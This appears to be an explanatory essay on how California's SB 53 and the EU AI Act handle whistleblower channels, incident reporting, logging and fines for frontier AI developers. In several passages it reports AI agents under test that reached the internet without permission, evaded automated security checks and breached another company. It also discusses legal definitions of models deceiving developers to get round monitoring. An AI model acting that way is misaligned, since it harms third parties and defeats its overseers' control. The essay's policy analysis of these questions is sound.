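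A quarter is a long time in AI development, though. Suppose an OpenAI employee had used the channel on 26 May 2026, when agents had already reached the internet without permission. If the company had already briefed its directors that quarter, it could have waited until 30 September to tell them about the report, about eleven weeks after the breach of Hugging Face. Urgent concerns still have to go through managers and on-call staff.

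Only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", has a right to the channel. That probably includes a safety researcher but not a product engineer who came across the same danger. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

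Other employees still gain some protection from SB 53, because an older California law protects anyone who reports suspected lawbreaking, and SB 53 made several kinds of conduct illegal, such as misleading the public about a company's safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this wider range of reportable problems as the act's major success in this area.

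The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The GPT-4o update, the Tumbler Ridge account and Meta's rules on romance with children would fall outside this definition.

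### The legal test for retaliation

Frontier developers may not punish covered employees for reporting such a danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Employees are also protected when they tell someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not list outside evaluators, so it would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR as such, though it might protect him if he raised the same concern in a message to his manager.

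An employee who sues has to show that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had not made the report. If the evidence left a judge only 60 per cent sure that the company would have dismissed the person anyway, the company would lose.

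This division of the burden is sensible because the company holds the personnel files that show how it treated other people. Judges can also order temporary relief before a trial, and must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. This requirement responds unusually directly to the silence that can follow a dismissal. Luskin (2025) welcomed the internal channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but argued that the protections as a whole fell short.

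### Incident reports and fines

SB 53 also requires developers to send reports to the state, which creates records outside the company's control. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these documents through a records request.

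The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Only the attorney general can seek it. The fine covers failures to publish required documents or report incidents, false statements, and breaches of a large developer's own safety framework. It does not cover the anonymous channel, because the rules on that are in the state's labour code. Enforcement of those rules seems to depend mainly on employees who are willing to sue.

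The rule on frameworks comes closest to regulating the decision. Large developers must publish how they review risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and they must follow what they publish. A company could therefore be fined for continuing past a threshold at which it had promised to stop. But the company sets the threshold and may loosen it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

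No fine or lawsuit by the attorney general under SB 53 has become public. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second accusation, made in September by the Midas Project, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control.

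The first official figures are due from 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will give anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general's office will do the same for the reports it receives from employees. Neither set has to include concerns that stayed inside a company, and the act does not require companies to publish those. Outsiders will therefore still not know how many people used the internal channels or whether a launch changed as a result.

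### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's logging rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as recruitment or credit decisions, and others because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not usually classed as high-risk.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems are working. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the log must also name whoever verified a match. Otherwise the rule covers only what the system did, not what people decided about it, so the audit trail it produces is incomplete.

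The system's provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which is a short period for an investigation. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI flagged the account, and a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period would already have deleted those from the time of the flag.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

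| Rule | Step it mainly affects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: anonymous internal channel | Passing a concern up | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53: incident reports to the state | Recording | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 53: following the company's own framework | Deciding | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Act: automatic logs for high-risk systems | Noticing and recording | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
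| AI Act: incident reports on high-risk systems | Recording and carrying out corrections | Formally in force since August 2026, but with little to apply to |
| AI Act: incident reports on the largest models | Recording | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU whistleblower protection for AI Act reports | Passing a concern up | In force since 2 August 2026 |

Parliament and the member states postponed the rules that define which AI systems are high-risk, but not the rule that requires providers to report serious incidents involving those systems. The reporting rule therefore probably has no practical effect before December 2027. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider will then have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 in the most disruptive cases. It must also investigate, take corrective action, and inform the authorities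 before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The duties already apply to the largest general-purpose models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay (quoted by Mishcon de Reya). The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so outsiders may find it hard to see the first effects of enforcement.

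The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to give feedback on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August 2026, people who used the tool had confidentiality but no automatic legal protection from retaliation.

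According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, that protection now covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some member states may be late in applying it. It is therefore much wider than California's and does not depend on a danger to more than 50 people.

### The model that was never on the market

Under the EU AI Act, the duty to report incidents with one of the largest models begins when a company places that model on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Next Web pointed out that the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never placed on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the breach, may have been on the market by then. If so, OpenAI could have owed the AI Office a report on that model's role.

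Lawmakers had a reasonable motive for the exclusion, since a model in a laboratory was unlikely to harm anyone outside and researchers would waste time reporting every failed experiment. The breach weakened that argument because agents under test attacked another company, whereas a released model might have been supervised more closely.

California's law covers models that a company never releases, but its definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of the breach. Three of the four kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

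The breach arguably fits the fourth kind. METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But it is hard to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach qualifies under this law and similar ones in New York and Illinois.

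*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says failing to cover such an incident was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

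If SB 53's definition of a reportable incident had been broad enough to include unauthorised internet access by agents, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it to the state. The team noticed the access by 26 May, so the report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the breach. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a test, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and send it to the state under the company's name. The leaders who later said they had not known would probably have seen the report before it was sent.

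### What hotline records show

No study has yet measured whether these laws change decisions about AI. The best evidence from other fields comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million reports that employees had made through internal channels at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs such channels for employers.

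Stubben and Welch compared companies by how much they used their reporting channels. They measured use by the number of reports, how much information the reports contained and how often managers followed them up. An increase of one standard deviation in use, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 per cent less paid in settlements over three years.

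Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that more reports about theft, harassment or financial manipulation do not necessarily mean more problems. If so, directors who see reports double may be wrong to conclude that misconduct has doubled. A safety committee should likewise worry more about a channel that nobody uses than about a busy one.

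The study is much weaker evidence that channels prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Take 100 well-run companies that each face four lawsuits a year and 100 badly run ones that each face eight, and suppose the hotline has no effect on either group. If 80 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones have busy hotlines, the averages are

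busy hotlines: (80 × 4 + 20 × 8)/100 = 4.8 lawsuits

quiet hotlines: (20 × 4 + 80 × 8)/100 = 7.2 lawsuits.

Companies with busy hotlines face a third fewer lawsuits, although the hotlines did nothing.

Stubben and Welch partly address this by examining which kinds of company have more active channels. They can adjust for differences that appear in company data, such as size, but the quality of management is hard to measure. Their own explanation partly concedes the problem, because they interpret a high number of reports as a sign of "an effort by management to get ahead of problems", which is close to saying that these companies are better run. Counting managers' follow-up as part of an active channel makes it even harder to separate an active channel from good management.

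Every company in the data already had a channel, so the study cannot show what happens when a law forces a reluctant company to set one up. Avoiding a lawsuit also doesn't necessarily mean that a company changed its decision, since it might settle a complaint quietly and carry on as before. Better evidence could come from the EU, which requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel. Researchers could compare companies just above that threshold with those just below it.

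### A record for directors, or more paperwork

The main argument for mandatory channels is that a director who has received an employee's report cannot later claim that nobody mentioned the danger. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sometimes sue directors who consciously ignored warnings of serious lawbreaking. A plaintiff might also obtain the company's copy of the report through discovery, as New Mexico did with Meta's messages. Directors who expect to be questioned about a report have a reason to ask early what the company did about it.

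Critics can reply that the channels produce paperwork without giving anyone the authority to stop an AI system. A company can satisfy SB 53 by telling the employee every month that it has investigated the concern and taken no action, which would make the channel another case of symbolic compliance. In all six named cases that AIWI documented, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, though people whose internal reports succeeded would have had no need to go outside.

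SB 53 does not require decision-makers to change a decision because an employee raises a concern, and it gives no one inside the company the right to halt a launch. The EU's AI Act goes further. A provider with reason to believe that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and the appliedAI Institute notes that organisations using such a system must suspend its use if it presents a risk. But the company itself first judges whether it has such a reason, even if its staff disagree, and the EU has postponed these duties. Regulators can order a withdrawal, but only once they know of the problem.

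A record for directors would help most when executives have rejected a concern and the board does not know about it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring already had a written refusal. If the law covered them and the danger was serious enough, a report through the channel would have reached the directors, who could overrule those executives. The directors might have agreed with the executives, but they would have known about the warning when they decided.

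California could strengthen this effect without giving employees a veto. SB 53 requires a company to share its responses to concerns with directors, but not to say who rejected a concern or why. Requiring both would add little work and give directors a specific explanation to question.
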